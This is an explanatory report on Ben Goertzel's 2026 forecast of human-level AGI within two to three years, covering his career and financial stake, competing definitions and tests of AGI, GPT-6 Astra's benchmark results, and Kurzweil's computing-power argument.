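# Ben Goertzel's forecast of human-level AGI within two to three years

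## What Goertzel said in April 2026, and who he is

In April 2026 the American AI researcher Ben Goertzel forecast that human-level artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive within two to three years. AGI is AI that can handle the full range of intellectual tasks, including unfamiliar ones. Goertzel uses "human-level AGI" to mean a machine that has the general intelligence of a very capable person and can go well beyond its training. He said such a machine would make most human jobs obsolete. He also argued for a universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to every person with no means test or work requirement.

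He was speaking on *Work 2.0*, a podcast hosted by Rachel Wells, a Forbes contributor. The podcast is her own, not Forbes's, though she wrote up the conversation for Forbes. The episode, number 22, is listed as 20 April 2026. Counting from that date, his forecast is for human-level AGI between April 2028 and April 2029.

The fullest retelling of the Forbes piece is AI Domain News' *AI Will Kill Your Job in 3 Years*, a blog post that its publisher drafted with AI tools and an editor reviewed. *Blasé Capital Brain versus AI*, a column in the Indian newspaper The Pioneer, repeated the main quotation. The two agree on the substance, but only one of the four claims in the chain is in Goertzel's own words. The date appears only in paraphrase.

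| Claim | What the coverage gives | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level AGI arrives in two to three years | Goertzel's belief, in the writers' words | Paraphrase |
| Most jobs become obsolete after that | "the vast majority of human jobs become obsolete" | Quotation |
| A transition of some years comes in between | A comparison with the spread of generative AI since 2022 | Paraphrase |
| A basic income and widely shared benefits should follow | A statement that he advocates both | Paraphrase |

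The paraphrase of Goertzel's date is believable because he gave much the same answer elsewhere in 2026. He agreed with the podcaster Liron Shapira, in *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, that 2029 was still a good estimate, and allowed that the true date might be 2027 or 2032. In the interview he also endorsed a basic income, but the coverage includes no amount, source of funds or starting date.

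"Once you have a human-level AGI," Goertzel told Wells, "the vast majority of human jobs become obsolete." That statement is conditional and gives no date for the job losses. The headline at AI Domain News combines it with his AGI forecast, which makes three years the deadline for the reader's job. In the article itself, three years is the outer limit for the arrival of human-level AGI, and the upheaval at work comes afterwards. Goertzel compared this with generative AI, which produces text and images and which organisations took time to adopt after it reached the public in 2022. Its text systems, including ChatGPT, have at their core a large language model (LLM), a neural network that learns from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. He seems not to have said how long the transition at work would take. The columnist at The Pioneer, who hoped he was wrong, guessed that lives would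 change within five to ten years.

Goertzel also said that lawyers and graphic artists are going obsolete before plumbers, electricians and research mathematicians, an order that "wasn't obvious to anyone". He said prompt engineering, or wording requests to an AI system, had been the most important skill two years earlier but no longer was.

Because of this uncertainty, he advised workers to build strong relationships, communicate well, learn to "pivot rapidly and tap dance really fast", and become comfortable with themselves apart from any job. He said that accountants and others whose work a smarter computer could do should be ready to move into work where human contact still matters, such as nursing, teaching, public speaking and some coaching. He expected teachers to be among the last to be replaced.

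The third piece of advice is about life after the transition to superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human (Goertzel sometimes means more capable than all of humanity together). He told Wells that people will still have themselves, their friends and their families, "assuming it comes out beneficially for our species". Others tend to leave out that condition when they retell his picture of a utopia with little work in it. Goertzel also told Shapira that he expects a massive jump in capability within six to twelve months of the first human-level AGI, which is in some tension with the gradual transition. If so, employers would still be working out how to use that system when a much stronger one appeared, and the years after 2022 would be a poor guide to the pace.

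### Goertzel's career

Goertzel became interested in AI as a child. Around 1973, he paid about a dollar in a second-hand bookshop in New Jersey for *The Prometheus Project*, a book from the late 1960s in which the physicist Gerald Feinberg predicted machines smarter than people within a few decades. As a teenager, he tried to write AI programs on an Atari computer with 16 kilobytes of memory, and found that ideas that had seemed certain to work did not. Academic AI bored him. He told Shapira it was "locked up in rule-based expert systems", programs that follow rules written by hand. He studied mathematics instead, reasoning that it would not go out of style, and received his PhD from Temple University in 1990, at 23.

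His first AI company, Webmind, started during the internet boom of the late 1990s and closed in 2001. The web had convinced him that AI should run as the internet does, on many machines around the world with no central owner or controller, and that belief has shaped nearly everything he has founded since. Eliezer Yudkowsky, now one of the best-known proponents of the view that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, gave a talk at Webmind urging the staff to stop. The two men were nonetheless close for a time. Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sponsored some of Goertzel's early work on AGI, and the introduction to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Ben Goertzel* (2020) lists him as a former director of research there.

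After Webmind he co-founded OpenCog, an open-source project to build human-level AI, and became its principal architect. His group now hopes to build AGI on its successor, the Hyperon framework. He has led the annual research conference on AGI since 2006, and he heads the AGI Society, which runs it. For years the conference was small and its subject unfashionable, and keeping it going is probably his most solid contribution to the field.

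The wider public knows him better for Sophia, Hanson Robotics' humanoid robot, from his time as the company's chief scientist. As of 2018, Sophia ran on scripted speech, a chat system and OpenCog. Specialists mostly regarded the robot as a publicity stunt, and Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Facebook, called the project "complete bullshit".

Goertzel has not yet produced a system that outsiders would recognise as close to AGI, and he is fairly candid about this. His team's newest program, OmegaClaw, is an agent, meaning an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, usually an LLM running in a loop with tools and memory. OmegaClaw adds a structured long-term memory where it records its own past actions and conversations. Goertzel told Shapira that it was the first time in his AGI research that something practical had turned out far more capable than he expected. He added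 that the gain did not necessarily show up on benchmarks, and that the program was "piggybacking on LLMs", which other people built. He has no record of solving AGI, or large parts of it, before others did, so his standing as a forecaster rests on his long experience with the problem.

### The origin of the term AGI

Goertzel did not coin the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), though AI Domain News credits him with doing so and press coverage of the April interview calls him the "father of AGI". Mark Gubrud, then a graduate student at the University of Maryland, used the term in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security, but hardly anyone noticed it. Gubrud was worried about future weapons and wanted a name for systems that would rival or surpass the human brain and could do any work that otherwise needed human intelligence.

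The term came up again a few years later, apparently independently. Goertzel was looking for a title for a collection of papers on machines with broad intelligence, as opposed to programs that only play chess or detect fraud. Shane Legg, who had worked for him at Webmind and later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". The book, which Goertzel edited with Cassio Pennachin, has that title and is dated 2005. Goertzel says it "put that name on the map", which is fair. A profile of him by the Info-Tech Research Group, an advisory firm, makes the similarly modest claim that AGI is "a term he helped popularize".

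Calling Goertzel the "father" of AGI overstates his part in the idea even more than his part in the name. The founders of AI research in the 1950s already wanted machines that could think about anything, and Goertzel himself came across the idea as a small boy, in Feinberg's book. The LLMs that made AGI a commercial goal do not derive from his designs. It would be more accurate, and still to his credit, to call him an organiser and populariser.

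The name has since come into wide use without an agreed meaning. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of chip maker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought so too. Neither gave a definition or a test, as the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out.

### His stake in the forecast

Goertzel leads projects that raise money and issue tokens on the prospect of AGI. The oldest is SingularityNET, which he founded in 2017 to provide decentralised infrastructure for AI, a network of independently owned computers that no single owner can control or switch off. It raised its first funds through an initial coin offering, a public sale of newly created digital tokens. It kept a stockpile of tokens to pay developers, which gains value when the token's price rises.

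In March 2024 SingularityNET joined two other blockchain projects, Fetch.ai and Ocean Protocol, in the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance (ASI Alliance). They planned to merge their tokens into one called ASI, with each SingularityNET token converting to about 0.43 ASI. According to BlockEden.xyz (2026), a blockchain services company, the combined tokens had a market value of $7.5 billion at the announcement, and Goertzel became the alliance's chief executive. He joked about the name to Shapira, saying, "Hype goes faster than technology."

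Ocean Protocol resigned from the alliance in October 2025 and withdrew its directors. The Block's *Ocean Protocol withdraws from AI token alliance with Fetch.ai and SingularityNET* attributed the departure to Ocean's wish to run its token independently. Fetch.ai then sued, and its lawyer alleged that Ocean had misled its partners about 600 million tokens supposedly set aside for community rewards. In a statement to CryptoSlate (*Crypto’s flagship AI project fractures*), Ocean's lawyer called the suit "very strange" and promised to contest it. By the time of the Shapira interview, ASI's market value was $541 million, about a fourteenth of the 2024 figure, though Ocean's exit makes the comparison inexact.

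Then, over a weekend in September 2026, a thief attacked the bridges of Fetch.ai, SingularityNET and NuNet, a partner project. Bridges are software that moves tokens from one blockchain to another. Toon (2026) reported in *$2M stolen in triple attack on Fetch.ai, NuNet, and SingularityNET* that the attacker drained 8.7 million genuine Fetch.ai tokens and created huge numbers of counterfeit ones, including 900 million of SingularityNET's. The attacker realised a profit of about $2.25 million, and the prices of the counterfeited tokens collapsed. The attacker also emptied a payroll contract of nearly $290,000. Bitquery, the firm that traced the theft, warned that the projects had not yet changed most of the signing keys, the secret codes that authorise transactions.

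This affects Goertzel's argument that decentralised infrastructure is the safe place to run AGI, because a network can run on thousands of machines and still depend on a few keys. It has no bearing on when AGI will arrive.

Anyone who believes that AGI is near, and that it may run on the alliance's network, has a reason to buy its ASI tokens. The alliance planned to launch its own blockchain towards the end of 2026. Goertzel gave the example of a customer who pays $500 a month in dollars for an AI assistant that runs largely on that chain. Behind the scenes, the payment becomes ASI tokens, which creates demand for them.

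His newest venture also needs conventional investors. OpenBGI (BGI stands for "beneficial general intelligence") is to have a foundation that holds the open-source code and protects the mission, and a commercial arm, OpenBGI Labs, that sells applications in fields such as medicine and robotics. The organisation was still taking shape around May 2026. In *OpenBGI is Building its Initial Network*, Goertzel appealed for experienced executives, researchers and "capital allocators positioned to deploy meaningful capital", and told them that human-level AGI could emerge in as little as 12 to 18 months.

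That is much sooner than the two to three years he had given Wells a few weeks earlier. Goertzel adds in the post that it could easily be 36 to 48 months instead, so the podcast figure falls within his range, and it would be unfair to say he made up a different forecast for investors. He was also saying that AGI was within reach long before he had a token to sell. Still, the short date comes first in the appeal for money, and the appeal's urgency depends on it.

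## What "human-level AGI" means and how one could tell

Whether Goertzel's forecast comes true depends on what counts as human-level AGI. By the loosest definitions in use, it has already arrived, sooner than he forecast. No computer could determine whether it has arrived by the most exact definition. When Greg Brockman and Jensen Huang said in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, the makers of the test on which OpenAI's new model had done best declined to call the model AGI.

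### Goertzel's own descriptions

Goertzel's clearest description of AGI dates from early 2024. In *AGI in 3 to 8 years*, Koetsier reports that he defines it as machines with "the general intelligence of a really smart human on their best day". This is a higher standard than the ordinary adult used in several other definitions, but it doesn't specify what the person is smart at. A gifted chemist on a good day still cannot read Hungarian or draft a lease, and LLMs overtook every individual in range of knowledge some years ago, so Goertzel must mean something other than breadth of knowledge.

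In the same interview, Goertzel described LLMs as narrow systems that look general. He said they cannot go very far beyond their training, but users seldom reach its limits because it includes most of what people have ever written down. He placed LLMs in "a little halo" around that material. A human-level AGI would "imagine and pivot and learn wild new things", taking big leaps into territory that its training did not cover.

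Goertzel thought AI might make 80 to 95 per cent of jobs obsolete without being AGI, because most paid work repeats what somebody has done before. By his own reasoning, heavy job losses by 2029 would not show that he had the date right.

An older definition of Goertzel's is easier to satisfy. Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*, quotes it from the book that gave the field its name. Under this definition, AGI systems have "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control", solve a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts, and learn to solve problems that they did not know about when they were built. Kahn objects that nobody can say what a reasonable degree is or which problems count. The definition was good enough to distinguish this research from work on narrow programs, but it is poorly suited to judging whether AGI has been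 reached.

Goertzel has also proposed or discussed practical tests. In the robot college student test, a robot enrols at a university, takes the same classes as other students and earns a degree. In the coffee test, a machine must enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. This is harder than it sounds, because the machine has to find the kitchen, recognise a coffee maker it has never seen and cope with whatever is in the cupboards. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* notes that people often attribute the coffee test to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. In *A Conversation with the AI Pioneer Who Coined 'AGI'*, Wilser lists a "PhD test" for human-level AGI among the subjects he discussed with Goertzel. The name suggests a machine that earns a doctorate.

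If so, the PhD test fits the idea of big leaps best, because a thesis has to contain something new, whereas exams test command of known material, at which LLMs excel. The robot student would struggle for a different reason. It would need in its third year what it had learned in its first, and today's models stop learning when their training ends.

### A formula for intelligence, and an objection to it

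The most exact definition in the field comes from Shane Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, went through psychologists' definitions of intelligence and boiled them down to an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then turned the sentence into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ

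Legg and Hutter treat the agent, π (pi), as a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives a probability for each possible next action. The environment, μ (mu), is a similar rule that gives a probability for each next observation and reward. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. The best policy with fair coins is to guess one head every time, but if the coins are biased, a good player notices after a while and changes the guess.

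V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, which Legg and Hutter cap at 1. Σ means adding up the results over all environments that a computer program could describe. There are infinitely many of these, so they cannot all count equally. Each environment's weight depends on K(μ), its Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that reproduces it. Every extra bit halves the weight, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about a millionth. The total, Υ (upsilon), is the agent's universal intelligence.

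The weighting is based on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Nearly everyone continues the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. Legg and Hutter give a polynomial that fits the same four numbers but continues with 58, which no intelligence test would mark as correct. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts their link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

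Υ is also hard to use in practice. A program can approach its value without ever reaching it, which is why Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, say that building a usable test from it is not straightforward. A bigger problem for Goertzel's forecast is that nobody has worked out the Υ of a really smart person, so nobody could say when a machine had passed it.

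Goertzel defines intelligence as the ability to achieve "complex goals in complex environments". This agrees in principle with Legg and Hutter's definition but differs in emphasis. Their formula gives the most weight to the simplest environments, while Goertzel focuses on the messy, complex ones people live in.

Goertzel also discusses open-ended intelligence, an idea that rejects defining intelligence in terms of an agent with a given goal in a given environment. In *Open Ended Intelligence*, Weinbaum and Veitas (2015) object that a goal is already a problem someone has posed, and that general intelligence begins earlier, in working out which problems there are. Adding a universal goal would not fix the formula, because any action that serves part of such a goal would harm another part. For Weinbaum and Veitas, intelligence is the process through which an agent, its boundaries and its purposes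 first take shape, and babies do something like this before they can say anything clear.

This helps to explain why Goertzel is unimpressed by systems that excel at problems people give them. But it can't help to date the arrival of AGI, because a forecast needs an event that two people who disagree can both recognise, and Weinbaum and Veitas concede that one can never speak clearly of their concept.

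### Definitions made for measurement

Legg has since adopted a more modest standard. His "minimal AGI" is a machine that can do the mental tasks most people can ordinarily do, which he called the "natural minimum bar" in an interview that Kahn quotes. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind with him, requires the full range of human cognitive abilities, including those that produce new science. He has suggested training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Goertzel's standard, a really smart human on their best day, lies somewhere between the two, since such a person is well above typical but usually short of Einstein.

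In March 2026 Legg and other researchers at Google DeepMind tried to make the minimum bar measurable. As Kahn reports, they named ten faculties, including perception, memory, learning, attention and social cognition, and proposed comparing AI systems with a representative sample of adults who have at least a secondary education. To count as AGI, a system would have to match the median person in all ten. The existing tests for five of the faculties were so weak that the researchers offered $200,000 in prizes for better ones.

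The most developed scoring scheme is that of Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, who require an AGI to be at least as versatile and as proficient in its thinking as a well-educated adult. They took the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human abilities that psychologists drew up from about a century of test results, and derived ten domains from it:

- general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics;
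- on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage and long-term memory retrieval;
- visual processing, auditory processing and speed.

Each of the ten domains is worth 10 points, and only a total of 100 counts as AGI. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero for long-term memory storage, which includes remembering a correction and applying it unprompted weeks later. The scheme leaves out physical skill, and Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the score does not predict how much work AI will automate.

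Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, criticises the equal weighting of the ten domains. A system that retains nothing from one session to the next loses only 10 points, though one might doubt that it is generally intelligent at all. This is a fair criticism of the score as a measure of progress, but it matters less for deciding whether a system has reached AGI, because one with 90 points still has not. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the scheme with fixing its domains in advance, so that no system can pass because the domains were chosen to suit it, but finds it unclear whether performance in response to prompts is enough. It also points out that the scheme measures breadth across domains, which is different from the ability to cope with conditions unlike those in training. Goertzel cares most about that ability, so a system could conceivably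 score 100 and still not be what he means by AGI.

*How to test for artificial general intelligence*, a proposal on the website of the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes a test in which a judge can design any task and reveals it to the machine only when the test begins. Developers cannot train for that task as they can for a published benchmark.

Forecasters can also describe a future world without using the term AGI. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) to choose between descriptions of progress by the end of 2030. In the fastest scenario, AI writes books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cancer cures on its own. This scenario is easier to picture than a score, but its standard is much higher than Goertzel's, and no human has ever met all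 of it.

### The case of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. At the press briefing, Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" but thought it "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", according to *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). Asked by a reporter whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he said the term no longer had any contractual effect and had become a "mission concept or spiritual concept". OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft had once depended on the term and by 2023, according to Kahn, had reportedly defined AGI as technology able to generate at least $100 billion in profits.

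Huang posted his declaration three days after the launch. It was his second of the year, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. In March the podcaster Lex Fridman had asked him how soon an AI could build a technology company worth a billion dollars, and Huang said "I think we've achieved AGI", adding that the company need not stay that valuable. Huang has an obvious interest in the matter. Revell (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, reports that Astra was trained on more than 100,000 Nvidia processors, with 400,000 more on the way.

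The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a co-author of the Hendrycks definition, replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* disagrees and accuses sceptics such as Marcus of changing the standard for AGI to something closer to superintelligence.

The AGI Society published its comparison on 10 September. The society has an interest in the outcome, since Goertzel, its head, hopes to build AGI himself and would have lost the race if OpenAI had already built it. The comparison is still useful because it checks Astra's results against tests that researchers proposed long before anyone had a stake in Astra.

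Astra's results vary widely across individual benchmarks. It scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use. It scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools, and only 41.4% on AutomationBench. The society also mentions the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, for which OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution within days of the launch. By OpenAI's account, a stronger internal model produced the proof, while Astra formalised and checked it. The society sensibly concludes that one should not credit a single system with the combined abilities of several.

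It then goes through the proposed tests of general intelligence. The oldest is Alan Turing's Imitation Game, in which a machine has to pass for human in conversation. The society relies on evidence from earlier GPT models for that test and for the Lovelace Test, in which a machine has to create something its designers cannot explain. The other tests include the coffee test, the robot student, Nils Nilsson's employment test, and a practical test by José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe that is related to the Legg and Hutter measure, as well as benchmarks for video games, robots, scientific discovery and driverless cars. The society finds that nobody has directly evaluated Astra on some of the proposed dimensions of general intelligence, and that there is no generally accepted empirical test of AGI.

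#### The two scores on ARC-AGI-3

The strongest evidence in Astra's favour comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to find out by experiment what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores for the same set of games, 62.7% and 99.9%.

The two scores differ because of the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. ARC Prize's standard harness treats every company's models alike, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The second harness, the provider adapter, also preserves Astra's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories. With the adapter, Astra ran about 3.7 times as fast and, on the games it solved with both harnesses, used roughly half as much text. The gap persisted at every effort setting, with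 standard scores of at most 62.7% and adapter scores of at least 96.7%.

Both figures depend on a harness, though The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* treats the lower one as the figure the benchmark supports. The standard harness is clearly better for comparing different companies' models, but the adapter seems fairer for comparing Astra with people, because the people who played the games also remembered their reasoning between moves. ARC Prize, however, thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the standard conditions.

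ARC Prize had set a human baseline by testing about 500 members of the public and taking the median number of actions among those who completed each level. Astra, with the adapter, needed fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels and about half as many on average. ARC Prize says it had expected people to keep their lead on this measure.

ARC Prize still does not call Astra AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill that a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and the games are closed worlds with fixed rules. This does not move the goalposts, because ARC Prize said when it launched the benchmark that a perfect score would not prove AGI. In ACS's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*, the AI researcher Toby Walsh says that the games measure fluid intelligence and adaptive efficiency, which are a specific part of intelligence. He doubts that there will ever be a single test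 for AGI.

Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026) reports two more weaknesses that bear on Goertzel's bar. Astra invented a compact notation to keep track of the games, but it discarded the notation after use and could not build on it in later tasks. It can also work alone for 12 hours when the required success rate is 50%, but for only 70 minutes when the required rate is 80%.

#### How Astra fares on each definition

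| Definition or test | What it asks for | Astra in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Turing's Imitation Game | Pass for human in conversation | Met, on evidence from earlier GPT models |
| Human baseline on ARC-AGI-3 | Learn new games in as few actions as the median person | Met with the adapter, though ARC Prize does not equate this with AGI |
| Goertzel's book definition | Some self-understanding, varied problems, learning of new ones | Arguably met, depending on "reasonable degree" |
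| OpenAI's 2018 charter | Outperform humans at most economically valuable work, with high autonomy | Not met |
| Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks | Succeed at eight or more | Not met |
| Coffee test, robot student | Act in the physical world | Not shown; Astra is software without a body |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | 100 points over ten domains | Undecided; their paper scores only GPT-4 and GPT-5 |
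| Legg's minimal AGI, DeepMind's ten faculties | Match typical people across the board | Undecided; some of the tests are still missing |
| Legg and Hutter's formula | A high Υ | Undecidable in practice |
| Goertzel's smart human | Big leaps beyond training | Probably not met |

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as outperforming people at most economically valuable work. Much of that work is physical, and a system that scores 41.4% on AutomationBench and becomes unreliable after about an hour does not outperform people at most of the rest. The ten tasks come from a bet between Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage, and include writing a book of Pulitzer quality and making a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. *On Progress Toward AGI*, a thread on Physics Forums, quotes Marcus as saying around the time of the launch that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of them. That may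 already be too harsh, because one task is to turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check, and OpenAI reports that Astra did this for the proposed Navier–Stokes proof. Even if that counts, AI is still far from succeeding at eight of the ten.

The verdict on Goertzel's own standard is the least certain. Astra learned unfamiliar games faster than most people, which is more than he thought LLMs could do in 2024. But learning a game with fixed rules and a hidden goal is a small leap. Astra also kept nothing from it afterwards, whereas a really smart human would still remember a clever notation they had worked out the day before.

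### What would settle the forecast by April 2029

Goertzel has attached no test to his date, so any criteria have to come from his descriptions. On a reasonable reading, a single system, open to independent examiners, would have to do at least as well as a well-educated adult in all ten of the Hendrycks domains, including long-term memory. This would test its generality. To test for the leaps he describes, examiners could use something like the PhD test. They would choose problems in several unrelated fields after the system's training had ended, give it months to work on them with no more supervision than a doctoral student gets, and judge whether the results were original and sound. If a system met both criteria by 20 April 2029, it would be hard to deny that Goertzel had been right, even if another group had built it, since he does not specify that his own group will.

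A test of the forecast is better if it doesn't require a body, as the coffee test and the robot student test both do. A smart human's intelligence does not depend on good hands, and we would learn little about Goertzel's claim from a delay in robotics.

Goertzel's forecast would be wrong if, at its deadline, the best systems still needed their developers to retrain them before they could keep a new skill, or if they worked reliably only on tasks close to their training. A harder case is a machine that makes major advances only in mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. AI has already come close to this. Such a machine would be remarkable, but the forecast would still be wrong because Goertzel predicted general intelligence.

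Neither company announcements nor a perfect score on any single benchmark should count for or against the forecast. If human-level AGI came before April 2028, the forecast would technically be wrong, though few people would hold that against Goertzel. If it came in 2031, his two-to-three-year claim would have failed, but the date would still fall within the wider range he gave Shapira. He should lose credit for that, but less than a forecaster who had named only 2029.

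Goertzel expects capability to jump rapidly after the first human-level AGI, which gives another way to check a claim that it has been built. If someone declares the milestone reached in 2028 and the next year brings only ordinary progress, either the declaration was premature or Goertzel was wrong about the jump.

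## The argument from growing computing power

Goertzel's date rests first on a forecast by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who predicted in 1999, and again in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), that computers would reach human-level intelligence by 2029. Few experts agreed at the time. In *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*, Kurzweil recalls that 80 per cent of those at a Stanford conference on the prediction expected it to take at least a century. Goertzel told Shapira that he had agreed with Kurzweil on 2029 from the start and that the world is "basically on track". In late 2024 he had told a reporter that his own estimate was about the same as Kurzweil's, according to TechRadar's *Well the end of aging and death wouldn’t be bad*.

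In Goertzel's retelling, Kurzweil plotted the growth of computing and saw that by 2029 a machine on a desk or in a server rack would roughly match a human brain. He then assumed that the software would catch up. The argument has four premises:

1. The computing power that a dollar buys grows exponentially.
2. A number of operations per second can stand for what the brain does.
3. Affordable machines reach that number by about 2029.
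4. Once the hardware exists, the software follows.

### Kurzweil's figures

Kurzweil estimated the brain's processing from parts of it that engineers could already imitate, such as the retina. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the retina detects edges and movements ten million times a second and that a computer needs about 100 instructions for each detection, or a billion instructions a second. The whole brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as the neurons doing this work, so scaling up by weight gives roughly 10^14 (100 trillion) instructions a second. Similar estimates for hearing and for the cerebellum gave 10^14 to 10^15. Kurzweil used 10^16 to be cautious. He thought that simulating every neuron in detail would take about 10^19, but that intelligence did not require it.

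In 2005, $1,000 bought a personal computer capable of a little over 10^9 calculations a second. Kurzweil's chart projected that the same money would buy 10^16 calculations a second by 2025, which is about 23 doublings in 20 years, or one every ten months. He then moved the date up to around 2020, because he expected specialised chips and the idle capacity of computers on the internet to make computing cheaper still. He thought the software would take about a decade longer, because he expected it to come from reverse-engineering the brain.

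Goertzel's retelling changes Kurzweil's argument by having the hardware arrive in 2029. Kurzweil expected it about nine years earlier and got 2029 by adding time for the software. According to a timeline in the German magazine Computerwoche, he expected $1,000 to buy a thousand times the brain's capacity by 2030.

The two men also predict different milestones. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil says his prediction is about the Turing test, under the rules of his bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, which are much harder than other versions. LLMs have already passed looser versions, which makes his forecast look good. But a machine could converse like a person and still not make the big leaps beyond its training that Goertzel requires.

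### What a dollar of computing buys

The price of computing has kept falling exponentially, but more slowly than the 2005 chart assumed. In his 2024 book, Kurzweil put the gain in computing per dollar since 2005 at about 11,200-fold after inflation, with a doubling every sixteen months. Doubling every ten months would have produced a gain of around two million-fold over the same 18 years or so. His latest figure is half a trillion calculations a second per dollar, or 5 × 10^14 for $1,000, which is a twentieth of what he had expected for 2020.

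Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, measured the performance of the chips that companies bought. Since 2023, the performance a dollar buys has grown by about 49% a year, doubling every 1.7 years. By the end of 2025, a dollar bought 1.4 × 10^12 bit-operations a second, a unit that multiplies each operation by the number of binary digits it handles. For the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI, that is about 9 × 10^13 operations a second for $1,000. Kurzweil's figure is higher at least partly because he used the best machine available, while Epoch AI averaged over all sales.

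If prices keep improving at 49% a year, $1,000 will buy about 4 × 10^14 operations a second at the start of 2030. The Computerwoche timeline put the figure at 10^19, more than 20,000 times as many.

Kurzweil's forecast of computing prices was badly wrong. That weakens the 2029 date less than it might seem to, because the first AGI does not have to run on a $1,000 computer. Buyers spent about $60 billion on AI chips in the last quarter of 2025 alone. At the average price, that bought about 5 × 10^21 operations a second, equivalent to half a million human brains at Kurzweil's estimate of 10^16 each. If the 2029 date turns out to be right, it will be partly because computing was more expensive than Kurzweil expected but companies were willing to buy enormously more of it.

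### How much computing the brain does

Any figure for the brain's computing power is an estimate of what a computer would need to imitate it, because the brain does not do arithmetic on stored numbers. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) points out that the exact timing of signals and the chemistry around a neuron can matter, and that neurons behave partly at random. The estimate depends on how much of this detail one thinks a computer has to copy.

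Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods:

- modelling the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce what it can do;
- scaling up from a part that machines can already imitate, as Kurzweil did;
- using the brain's energy supply and the laws of physics to set an upper limit;
- using the rate at which the brain's parts communicate.

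Carlsmith found estimates from 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second plausible, and thought it more likely than not that 10^15 is enough to match the human brain, given the right software. He thought there was a less than 10 per cent chance that more than 10^21 is needed. He gave Kurzweil's method less weight than modelling the brain's mechanisms, partly because the retina may not be typical of the rest of the brain.

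Later authors have not narrowed the range. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10^16 but says that the question "has no canonical answer" and that published estimates range from 10^15 to 10^17. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) estimates between about 10^17 and 6 × 10^18. The machine-learning researcher Tim Dettmers estimated 10^21, called even that too low, and concluded that the hardware was out of reach for this century. A reply to him, *Comments on The Singularity is Nowhere Near*, treats how much computing power brain-like algorithms need as an open question. Kurzweil has lowered his own figure to 10^14.

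The table applies Epoch AI's average price for the end of 2025 to several of these estimates, on the assumption that the 49% annual improvement continues. It includes only the cost of the chips, running at their peak speed.

| Operations per second | Whose estimate | Cost of the chips, end of 2025 | Year when $1,000 buys them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | Kurzweil, 2024 | $1,100 | 2026 |
| 10^15 | Carlsmith's best guess | $11,000 | 2032 |
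| 10^16 | Kurzweil, 2005 | $110,000 | 2037 |
| 10^17 | Top of Carlsmith's plausible range | $1.1 million | 2043 |
| 10^21 | Dettmers | $11 billion | 2066 |

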